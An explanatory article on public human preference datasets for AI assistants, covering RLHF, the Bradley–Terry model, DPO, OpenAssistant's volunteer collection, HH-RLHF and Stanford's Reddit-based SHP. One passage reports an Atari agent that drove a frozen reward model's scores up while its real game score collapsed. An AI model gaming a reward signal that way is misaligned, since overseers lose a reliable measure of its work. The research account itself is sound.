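# Public human preference datasets for training AI assistants, and their limits

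## What preference data are and how models learn from them

A preference dataset contains prompts, responses to them, and judgements of which responses are better or how good each one is. The people who make these judgements, called annotators, may be volunteers, paid workers or users of a chat service. In some datasets a language model does the judging, and its labels are called AI feedback. Developers use preference data to train AI assistants in qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or the right amount of detail.

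A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. At that stage it can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, without further training, gave George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and they use preference data in one part of it.

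### From one choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. A prompt from Lambert, in which a user is panicking because they have to give a presentation tomorrow, can illustrate each step.

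Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses, token by token, so that it can produce answers for people to compare. OpenAI's contractors wrote such examples for an SFT dataset with about 13,000 training prompts. Each example shows the model one good way to answer and no bad ones.

The fine-tuned model now generates two candidate responses to the panicking user. Response A acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick practice run and a good night's rest. Response B says to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. An annotator reads both and picks A. The dataset stores this comparison as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Comparing two responses is usually quicker than writing a good answer, which is much of the method's appeal. But the label is purely relative. Lambert points out that both responses to a prompt may be wrong, in which case the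 chosen one is only less bad than the other.

An assistant will receive many prompts that no annotator has seen, so developers use preference data to train a reward model, which can score responses to new prompts as well. They usually make the reward model from the SFT model by adding a small layer that turns a prompt and response into a single number, the reward. OpenAI trained its reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

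Fitting rewards to choices requires an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which many datasets for training assistants take for granted, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

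where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that a partly trained reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.731. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded choice. Here it is −ln 0.731, or 0.313.

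If the annotator clicked the wrong button and the dataset lists B as the chosen response, the loss rises to 1.313, because the reward model assigned that outcome a probability of only 0.269. A comparison's effect on the reward gap is proportional to the probability that the model assigned to the opposite of the labeled outcome, which is 0.269 for the correct label and 0.731 for the reversed one. At this point in training, the mistaken label therefore has about 2.7 times as much effect as the correct label would have had.

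The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.731. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every reward leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward learned from comparisons can therefore rank the answers to one prompt, but it has no fixed zero above which an answer counts as good, and comparing scores across prompts is risky.

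The formula also gives each response a single reward, regardless of who is judging. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the best-fitting difference between their rewards is about 1, whether all 100 found the choice close or 73 strongly preferred A and 27 just as strongly preferred B. Single rewards also cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although Lambert warns that measured preferences may well not follow a consistent order.

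With a reward model in hand, developers go back to the assistant. It generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here, without any human labels, so the annotator's choice of A over B reached the assistant only by way of the reward model, along with whatever the reward model had got wrong. The quantity to maximise is

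average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the assistant's probabilities differ from those of the SFT model, and β controls how strongly that difference is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the assistant may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

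OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, trained this way, to those from the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Those models are now long out of date, but a qualification from Ouyang and colleagues still applies. They wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

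### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

RLHF takes a lot of computation and is hard to run because it uses several models and needs new responses throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues developed a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

The argument starts from the RLHF objective above. For any given reward, that objective has an exact solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward / β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Write q(A) for the starting model's probability of response A and p(A) for that of the ideal trained model. Solving for the reward gives

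r(A) = β ln(p(A) / q(A)) + c

where c depends on the prompt alone. Computing c would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there c cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(p(A) / q(A)) − β ln(p(B) / q(B)))

Every term on the right is a probability that a language model can compute, so developers can replace p with the assistant's own probabilities and minimise the same loss as before. If β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of A by 6 and lowered that of B by 4, the implied difference in rewards is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1. The probability that A is preferred is again 0.731, and the loss is 0.313.

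In 2023 tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. It affected the use of public data more than those tests suggest, because it runs on a fixed file of comparisons, so anyone with a downloaded dataset and modest hardware can try it. Rafailov and colleagues intended this kind of reuse, and they advise first fine-tuning a substitute on the chosen responses if the SFT model behind a public dataset is unavailable. Lambert describes a series of well-known models that used DPO or a variant, from Zephyr in October 2023 to Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

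According to Lambert, preference data work best when the candidate responses come from the model being trained or a close relative of it. Models differ in how they phrase things and in the mistakes they make, so a new model learns less from a comparison between two responses it would never write. A published dataset is limited to responses from the models its makers had at the time.

Preference training has also become a smaller part of a longer process. Tülu 3, in late 2024, was trained on about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. By 2026, reinforcement learning of this kind was done on a far larger scale, and several developers were training specialist models for fields such as mathematics and code, then merging their skills into a single model. In Lambert's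 view, the role left for preference data is to teach what programs can't check, mainly style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Comparisons, rankings, ratings and explanations

The choice of A over B is one of four kinds of record that an annotator can leave behind.

| Record | For the presentation prompt | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A is better than B | The direction of the choice | How good either response is, and why A won |
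| Ranking | A, then C, then B | The order of several responses | The size of the gaps, the overall level, the reasons |
| Rating | Helpfulness: A 4 out of 5, B 3 out of 5 | A level for each response, sometimes for each of several qualities | Differences too small for the scale, the reasons |
| Written explanation | "A calms the user before giving advice" | The reasons | A number that training can use directly |

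Comparisons are the most common of these for language models. One justification is that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one, though *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) presents this as an assumption, not a finding. A comparison can also carry a strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better", but developers do not always use it. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades of preference, but the reward model was trained only on which option was preferred.

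A ranking can be split into pairwise comparisons, so *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts rankings and comparisons in one class. For example, a ranking of four responses yields six pairs. These pairs provide less information than six separate judgements because they all come from one person's reading of one prompt.

Ratings can also be turned into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring response as the chosen one, but this misses some preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators both rated and compared the same pairs of responses. The two kinds of label agreed closely overall, but when two responses had the same helpfulness score on the five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Unlike comparisons, ratings give each response its own score, or a separate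 score for each quality if the form asks for it. A reward model can learn to predict those scores directly, and attribute-conditioned training gives them to the assistant as part of its input so that a user can later ask for, say, a less verbose answer.

Written explanations hold the most information but have been the hardest to use. A comparison doesn't show whether A won for its warmth, its advice or its length. An explanation can, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites an estimate that it takes about three times as much of the annotator's time. Wang and colleagues collected explanations along with their comparisons and trained reward models to write an explanation before giving a verdict. The best result with full explanations was 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, against about 93 for the best models trained on ratings or on comparisons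 alone. Training the same kind of model to output only the verdict raised the score to 90.0, so writing explanations made the results worse, at least for that method and that year's models. Written criteria have since become useful in another form. Lambert describes how developers now have language models draw up a rubric, a checklist for one particular prompt, and use the grades as rewards, with gains in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

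### Community-collected data, strictly and loosely

Strictly, preference data are community-collected when volunteers knowingly build a shared public resource. The clearest case is OpenAssistant, which Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues released in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) after more than 13,500 volunteers had contributed. More loosely, the term covers any human preference data released to the public, regardless of who did the work or paid for it. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is community-collected only in this loose sense, because a small group of hired contractors produced it. Neither sense covers datasets in which a language model supplied all the labels. The loose sense applies below, with a note wherever the annotators were volunteers.

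Most large companies keep their preference data private, and Lambert reports that the industry considers such data a substantial competitive advantage. A single human judgement cost a dollar or more in 2026. Public datasets let people who can't afford to collect their own data train reward models and compare methods. They are also nearly the only place where outsiders can look up what annotators saw and how they chose.

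## Data written and ranked by volunteers: OpenAssistant

The volunteers who built OpenAssistant wrote the prompts and nearly all of the responses, then reviewed and ranked each other's work. In most preference datasets, people judge responses written by a model. The volunteers started in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and hoped to train an open alternative to it. Such human writing is now a tiny part of what is publicly available. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pool of preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, over 99% of which contain a prompt or response written by a language model.

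### How a conversation grew

OpenAssistant stores each conversation as a tree. The root is an opening prompt, such as "Why can't we divide by 0?", and every reply branches off from the message it answers. Volunteers write the messages for both prompter and assistant, and the two roles alternate. Any path down from the root is a conversation that makes sense by itself. Several volunteers can answer the same message, so their answers can be compared as responses to the same prompt.

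Kilcher and colleagues list the settings in use when they published the first release. Each prompt or follow-up could receive two assistant replies, each assistant reply received one follow-up, and a tree was meant to reach nine messages. A full tree could therefore consist of the opening prompt, two answers, a follow-up to each answer, and two answers to each follow-up. Such a tree contains three pairs of answers to the same message, so it yields three comparisons. The organisers changed the settings during collection, and real trees vary.

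Nobody had to write a whole conversation. The website handed out one small job at a time, either at random or by the volunteer's choice, so that people who soon lost interest still left something usable behind. There were five types of task:

- Create a prompt. This was the most oversubscribed job, and the organisers had to ration how many new prompts went forward.
- Reply as the assistant. Volunteers often had to look things up first. Many reported that they enjoyed this task most.
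- Reply as the prompter, for example by asking for clarification or changing the subject. Variety mattered more than polish here.
- Label a prompt or reply. Volunteers marked spam and breaches of the guidelines, and rated qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and politeness on five-point scales.
- Rank assistant replies. Volunteers dragged two or more replies into order, and could also mark all of them as factually incorrect.

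In its guidelines, OpenAssistant told volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first when ranking replies, to ignore their personal beliefs and the length of a reply, and to mark down replies that lacked necessary warnings. They were to rank a reply that admitted to not knowing the answer below a correct one but above an incorrect one. To the extent that volunteers followed these rules, a reward model trained on their rankings learns the project's idea of a good assistant as well as the volunteers' own tastes.

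Software tracked each tree by assigning it one of ten states, which are listed in LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, a technical page from the German nonprofit behind the project's website. On the main route, three volunteers reviewed a new prompt, and the threshold for acceptance was 0.6, which means two approvals out of three if each review counted equally. An accepted prompt then entered a lottery. If it was picked, its tree moved to the growing state, in which the website gave out tasks for replies and labels until the tree reached its target size. Volunteers then ranked the competing replies, with three rankings required for each set. The software merged the rankings and marked the tree as ready for export.

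Trees could also be stopped before they were finished. If reviewers judged a prompt to be spam or unsuitable, its tree entered a state called "aborted low-grade". Moderators could halt a tree, and the software halted one when more than 25 people skipped replying to a message. The software also deleted any reply with more than four red flags.

### Points in place of pay

The website gave volunteers points for each finished task, with more for an assistant reply than for a prompt. Points raised a volunteer's level and counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A large share of the points came later and depended on other people's judgements. A reply earned extra points if others ranked it highly, and could lose points if they voted it down or labelled it as spam.

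This gave volunteers a reason to take care, but also to write whatever other volunteers tended to rank highly. The guidelines asked for concise assistant replies, but the form for writing them had a progress bar to encourage longer ones.

Volunteer moderators reviewed messages that others had flagged. They used a leaderboard called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received, so that a few moderators could find the worst offenders among thousands of accounts. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

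To check the results, Kilcher and colleagues ran 74,781 messages through Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is. Messages that moderators or the review process had removed had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for those that stayed. The moderators were evidently catching some abuse, but 4.6% is low, so toxicity can't have been the reason for most deletions. Kilcher and colleagues suggest factual errors and poor grammar as other reasons. Deleting a message also removed every reply beneath it, including good ones.

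### What the first release contained

The organisers released the data on 15 April 2023. In *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, Kilcher (2023) announced over 600,000 human-generated data points. Most of these must have been labels and rankings, because volunteers wrote only about 153,000 of the released messages.

The release holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mainly English and Spanish, with 461,292 quality ratings. The messages belong to 66,497 trees, but only 10,968 of those, about one in six, were complete, meaning that volunteers had gathered all the messages and moderation was over. Another 52,159 were single opening prompts still waiting in the lottery. These prompts make up almost a third of all the messages and contain no preference information because nobody had answered them. The complete trees hold 92,365 messages, and Kilcher and colleagues recommend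 using only these trees for most purposes. A few very active volunteers contributed a large share of the data.

Of the 161,443 messages, 8,576 are labelled as written by a model. At least some of these came from OpenAssistant's own early models. The label covers only the machine-written text that the organisers knew about. Volunteers could easily have pasted in other replies from ChatGPT, which was new, free and much faster than looking things up, and they had an incentive to do so because assistant replies earned the most points.

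The organisers tried to keep such text out by banning users they caught posting ChatGPT's answers and deleting those users' contributions. They also searched for and removed messages containing giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", and relied on volunteers to vote down replies that seemed generic.

None of these checks would catch a careful cheat, who could delete the giveaway phrase before posting. Other volunteers had little reason to vote down a fluent, accurate answer from ChatGPT. The guidelines also left a gap, since they prohibited copying from other sources, including ChatGPT, only if it was done "without editing". Phrase searches can also remove honest work. On topics such as medicine and law, volunteers were supposed to warn users that the assistant, as a language model, could be wrong, and a volunteer who followed that guideline closely might have written almost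 exactly the phrase that the filter was set to remove. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some ChatGPT text probably needs further filtering. Nobody knows how much remains, but any that does is counted among the 152,867 messages listed as human.

### Merging rankings that disagree

Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and they often disagreed. The organisers wanted a single order for each set to train a reward model, so they combined the rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987.

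Ranked pairs first counts how many rankers preferred each reply in every pair. It then goes through the winning preferences from strongest to weakest and locks each one in unless it contradicts those already locked in.

Suppose seven volunteers rank replies A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Each volunteer's ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle.

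| Preference | Rankers in favour | Rankers against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 2 | Locked in |
| B over C | 5 | 2 | Locked in |
| C over A | 4 | 3 | Skipped, because A is already above C by way of B |

The merged order is A, B, C. It breaks the cycle by going against only the smallest of the three majorities.

The reward model's training data does not record the cycle, however. Kilcher and colleagues split a merged order into all its pairs, here A over B, B over C and A over C, and gave every pair the same weight. The model is therefore trained to score A above C even though four of the seven volunteers preferred C, and this comparison counts as much as each of the two that five volunteers supported.

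Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the volunteers' 21 pairwise judgements would also put A first and C last, but only narrowly. The estimated probability that someone prefers A to B, or B to C, would be about 55%, and for A over C about 59%. Merging the rankings keeps the order but discards the margins. Outsiders can't recover them because the released files give only each reply's merged rank, not the individual rankings behind it.

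Cycles were probably uncommon. They are impossible with two replies to each message, as in the published settings. With three replies and three rankers, a cycle can occur only when every preference is 2 to 1, and the method then needs a separate rule for ties. A more general problem is that merging the rankings discards the margin, so a reply that won by 2 to 1 looks the same as one that won by 3 to 0.

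### The models trained on the data

The organisers used the data to fine-tune openly available models from the Pythia, Falcon and LLaMA families. These 2023 models are long outdated, but the results are the main evidence of how useful the data was at the time.

| Model | Standard tests, average | Elo rating from AI judges | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, original | 60.33 | – | – | – |
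| Pythia 12B, SFT | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 40B, original | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on top-ranked threads | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on mixed data | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 65B, original | 67.24 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA 30B, SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, SFT then RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

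The first column averages scores on seven tests of reading, common sense and science knowledge. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, comes from language models that judged other models' answers. OpenAI Evals is a general collection of tests, and HumanEval checks whether the code a model writes works.

Kilcher and colleagues write that models trained on OpenAssistant consistently beat the originals. Falcon scored 1.75 points higher on the standard tests after training. Pythia scored 0.05 points lower, which is too small a change to mean much but is not an improvement. For LLaMA, they compare a trained model with about 30 billion parameters to an original with 65 billion. The smaller model scored higher, which is impressive, but without a score for the original 30B model it is hard to tell how much of its result came from the new data.

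Rankings can also be used to select good examples for SFT, without a reward model. One of the two Falcon models was trained this way, using only the threads that volunteers had ranked highest. The other was trained on a mix of datasets that included code and school mathematics, with only about a third of the examples coming from OpenAssistant. The mixed data gave better results on OpenAI Evals and on code, while the top-ranked threads gave a higher Elo rating, above even ChatGPT's. The model trained on those threads scored 0.09 on HumanEval against ChatGPT's 0.72, so the AI judges were clearly rewarding something other than the ability to write working code.

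Comparing the two LLaMA 30B models helps show whether the rankings could train a useful reward model. RLHF raised the Elo rating by 89 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that judges would prefer the RLHF model's answer about 63% of the time. It also added half a point on the standard tests, but the score fell from 0.52 to 0.51 on OpenAI Evals and from 0.20 to 0.15 on HumanEval. There is only one result per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Many users told the organisers that the RLHF models followed instructions more closely, but the gains were much less uniform than those OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT the year before.

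### Are rankings of human writing a poor fit?

Kilcher and colleagues suggest that a difference in the ranking data could explain at least part of the gap. OpenAI's contractors had ranked responses from the company's own SFT model, and the reward model then scored responses from a closely related model. OpenAssistant's volunteers had mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers. The organisers were already collecting those rankings for quality control and spam filtering, and they reused them to train a reward model that had to score machine-written text.

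For example, two volunteers might explain why we can't divide by zero. One gives a careful argument with an example, and the other types a single hurried line with two spelling mistakes. Volunteers would clearly rank the careful answer higher, and from many such cases a reward model can learn that effort, spelling and layout go with better answers. An SFT model then writes two answers to the same question. Both are fluent and neatly laid out, but one contains a false step. Effort, spelling and layout don't help tell these answers apart, and the reward model may have had little training in detecting false steps.

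RLHF uses a KL penalty partly because reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar responses, a weakness researchers had demonstrated well before 2023. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment with Atari games in which researchers trained a new agent against a reward model that no longer received feedback. As training went on, the reward model gave the agent higher and higher scores while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

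*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a more theoretical reason. A reward model scores each response separately but learns those scores from comparisons between responses, so the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were compared. The paper instead proposes a model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. Such a model should depend less on where its training data came from, although the argument holds strictly only for an ideal model.

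Later experiments with DPO had mixed results. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a version of Mistral with very little post-training learned more from pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than from its own pairs, probably because Qwen's responses were better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through full post-training, did better with their own responses than with another model's. Data from elsewhere can evidently be worth using if they are good enough, at least early in post-training. These experiments don't directly test the OpenAssistant hypothesis, though, because the borrowed responses came from a model rather than people, and DPO doesn't use a separate reward model that has to score new text.

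In a direct test, the same volunteers would rank both human and machine answers to the same prompts. Researchers could then train one reward model on each set of rankings and check which model more often picks the better of two new machine answers. Kilcher and colleagues planned to collect rankings of their own SFT models' responses but had not done so when they published. Without such a test, it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as too few rankings or poorly chosen training settings. The reward models may also have been trained on data from outside OpenAssistant. In *More details on training data for reward model*, a user called reign12 asked the developers how one released reward model could have used HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as comparison data. If other data was used, the results are even weaker evidence about the volunteers' rankings. The hypothesis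 is plausible and fits what researchers know about reward models, but OpenAssistant's own results can't confirm it.

### The second release and the end of collection

Volunteers kept contributing after the first release. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* documents the final version, which includes everything volunteers added up to 5 November 2023. The organisers opened the dataset's public repository on 24 December.

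| | First release, April 2023 | OASST2, data to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trees | 10,968 | 13,854 |
| Messages in complete trees | 92,365 | 135,174 |
| Prompts waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 |
| All trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| All messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |

The number of messages in complete trees rose by 46%, so OASST2 is the better choice for anyone using the data now. But the work had slowed sharply, with volunteers finishing almost 11,000 trees in the first three months and fewer than 3,000 in the nearly seven months that followed. At the end, 63% of all trees were still a single unanswered prompt. Moderators had halted another 3,089 trees, and 1,708 had failed for low quality.

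OpenAssistant describes its set of complete trees as free of spam and deleted messages, but the accompanying statistics include 4,376 deleted messages in that set. Anyone who reuses it should filter on the field that marks deletions. A separate file holds 19,296 rejected messages, many of which had no problem worse than an incorrect language tag.

Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's summary in *YouTube: OpenAssistant is Completed* (2023), the organisers were satisfied that other teams had used the dataset in training, but could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. Volunteers had written and ranked the data for free, but the project also needed servers, software and supervision, and that need didn't shrink when contributions fell.

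### What volunteers have built since

Later projects have asked much less of their volunteers. In early 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and Argilla, which makes software for labelling data, started a series of short collective efforts. Hugging Face's *Data is better together* (2024) describes the first, in which about 350 people gave more than 11,000 ratings in a few days. They rated the quality of 10,000 prompts, not responses, so the result can help developers choose good prompts for a preference dataset but isn't one itself.

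The same community did produce a preference dataset in December 2024, but for images. Hugging Face's *Open Preference Dataset for Text-to-Image Generation by the 🤗 Community* (2024) reports that over 250 people compared 10,000 pairs of pictures made by two image generators. They could choose either picture, or say that both were good or both were bad, which keeps some of the absolute judgement that a plain comparison loses. Two or three people judged each pair, and the project gathered more than 30,000 responses in under two weeks. Participation was again very uneven. Some volunteers gave more than 5,000 judgements each, so two such volunteers would account for around a third of the total.

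Hugging Face's *Data is Better Together*, an undated overview of the series, lists these guided efforts as completed. Instructions remain for communities that want to build preference datasets by themselves, particularly in languages that have none.

FeeL, short for Feedback Loop, came closer to OpenAssistant's original purpose. Researchers from MIT, Hugging Face, IBM and other organisations launched it in March 2025 to improve open models in languages other than English. According to Hugging Face's *FeeL* (2025), users could chat with a model in their own language, give its answers a thumbs up or down, ask for another attempt, or rewrite an answer to sound more natural. Rewritten answers are especially useful because each can be paired with the original as a comparison, in which the rejected answer comes from the model being improved. The researchers planned to feed all this back into the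 model continuously. But the public dataset had only about 1,220 rows at its last update in July 2025, and the project page shows a runtime error for the app.

The French culture ministry and the state's digital affairs directorate run a much larger collection from unpaid participants through compar:IA, a public website that opened in October 2024. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote for one of them before the site reveals the models' names. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that by February 2026 visitors had entered more than 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and cast over 250,000 votes.

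This project is the opposite of OpenAssistant in several respects. Visitors don't need an account and receive no points, rankings or badges. They write only prompts, and the 104 available models write all the answers, so there is no mismatch between human replies in training and machine replies in use. A language model, rather than a team of volunteer moderators, screens conversations for personal data, and the organisers leave out the roughly 5% in which it finds any. Public money pays for the servers, so the project doesn't rely on its founders' spare time.

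It is debatable whether compar:IA counts as community-collected in the strict sense. Visitors are unpaid and tick a box to agree to the reuse of their data, but many presumably come for free access to a wide choice of models, not to build a dataset. Others come through school. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 as part of a national digital skills programme. They call participation entirely voluntary, though it may not feel that way to a student in a lesson. These motives matter more for how carefully people vote than for how many votes the site collects, and Termignon and colleagues accept that some users probably vote without reading both answers properly.

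Despite the open licence, developers also cannot train on all of the data. Answers from proprietary models, and from some models with public weights, may be used only for analysis and evaluation, so a developer who wants to train an assistant on the votes must first remove the pairs that contain them. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote their own replies, so the organisers could release the text for almost any purpose, including commercial training.

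## Data from paid workers, chat services and forum votes

Most people whose preferences appear in public datasets did not volunteer to build one. Some took a paid task, some wanted to try a new chat model for free, and some upvoted a forum comment without thinking of AI training. To understand what a model can learn from such data, a developer has to know who wrote the prompts, who or what wrote the responses, who judged them, and what the judges were asked. In OpenAssistant, mostly volunteers wrote the prompts and responses and judged the responses, and the ranking guidelines describe what they were asked to do. Other datasets differ on all four points, and some contain judgments that nobody asked for, such as forum votes.

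### Paid conversations: Anthropic's HH-RLHF

The "HH" in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset stands for "helpful" and "harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate task for each quality. In the helpfulness task, paid workers asked a model for help with anything that can be done in text. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The workers wrote the prompts, and language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, wrote the responses.

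In the harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* response. Suppose a worker asks for help with a bank robbery, and one response refuses while the other offers vague advice about timing. The worker picks the advice, and the conversation continues from it. Developers must reverse this label for training, so that the refusal counts as the better response.

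Having workers choose the more harmful response was a good way to explore failures, but it meant that harmlessness conversations tended to get worse as they went on, while helpfulness conversations got better. Bai and colleagues believed that this difference made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They advised other developers of harmless models to have workers mainly choose the response that improves the conversation.

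The question workers were asked strongly affected what a reward model learned. A model trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. A model that has learned to favour the response that does more of what the user wants will probably favour the response that gives robbery advice. Training on both datasets together largely solved this problem.

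Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Annotators for the later HelpSteer datasets rated correctness separately from helpfulness.

The reward models also had trouble with unfamiliar text. Their training comparisons contained only machine-written responses, so the unfamiliar text was written by people, the reverse of the problem suspected at OpenAssistant. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the models picked the better response 86% of the time, but they were confidently wrong in a few cases. In the worst case, which compared two human-written responses, they strongly preferred a polished account of US presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance, even though the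 account gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538.

Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, mostly from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic decided which workers to keep based on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, assuming that interesting writers would also be good judges. At the time of that selection, about 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

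The released comparisons don't show this concentration. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), each record consists of a conversation and two responses. The records omit worker IDs and the strength of each preference, which workers had indicated. If the data favour long answers, outsiders can't tell whether most workers preferred them or only a few who made many of the comparisons. They also can't train a reward model on some workers' choices and test it on those of others.

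Anthropic could have given each worker a code without naming anyone. Its separate collection of red-team transcripts gives each worker an arbitrary identifier and records which of two hiring platforms they came from. PRISM, a later dataset from other researchers, links each person's ratings to a survey about them. Anthropic soon began to use AI feedback for harmlessness, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes, while people continued to judge helpfulness.

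### Votes on a forum: Stanford Human Preferences

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, the topic sections of the forum Reddit, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Reddit users wrote the questions and comments, and other users voted on them, so the dataset required no hired annotators.

A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Scores alone are poor evidence of preference because early comments have more time to collect votes. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose one comment appears at 9 a.m. and reaches a score of 40, and another appears at noon and reaches 60. The noon comment counts as preferred. If the scores were reversed, the 9 a.m. comment's lead might have come from the extra three hours, so SHP would leave the pair out. One numbered rule on the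 dataset's page gives the order backwards, but the rest of the page and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describe the preferred comment as the later one.

The timestamp rule addresses only one bias. Reddit also shows scores publicly, and a high score attracts more upvotes. The same comment can also appear in many pairs. SHP takes up to 50 comments from a post, which could form 1,225 pairs, although the other conditions exclude most of them. The dataset therefore provides much less independent evidence than 385,563 separate judgements would.

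In an example on the dataset's page, someone asks how to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds, and a commenter suggests an enzyme that dissolves the connective tissue in citrus fruit. Suppose someone else replies with a joke two hours later and gets three times the score. SHP would record the joke as the preferred response because it was posted later and scored higher.

The timestamps rule out longer exposure as the reason for the joke's lead, so it is fair to conclude that voters liked the joke more. But SHP's labels are meant to reflect helpfulness, and nobody asked the voters which comment was more helpful. Stanford suggests training on pairs in which one comment has, for example, at least twice the other's score, since these give a stronger signal. That filter wouldn't solve the problem, because it would keep the joke and throw out a good answer that narrowly beat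 a slightly worse one.

Stanford's researchers reduced the risk by choosing subreddits where users value helpful comments with some objective basis. They still warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. The history subreddit, where moderators are strict and expect citations, supplies 3,541 pairs, less than 1% of the total. A science fiction subreddit supplies 32,945, and one where people try to change each other's minds supplies 41,646. It is unclear how often the preferred comment is a joke across the dataset.

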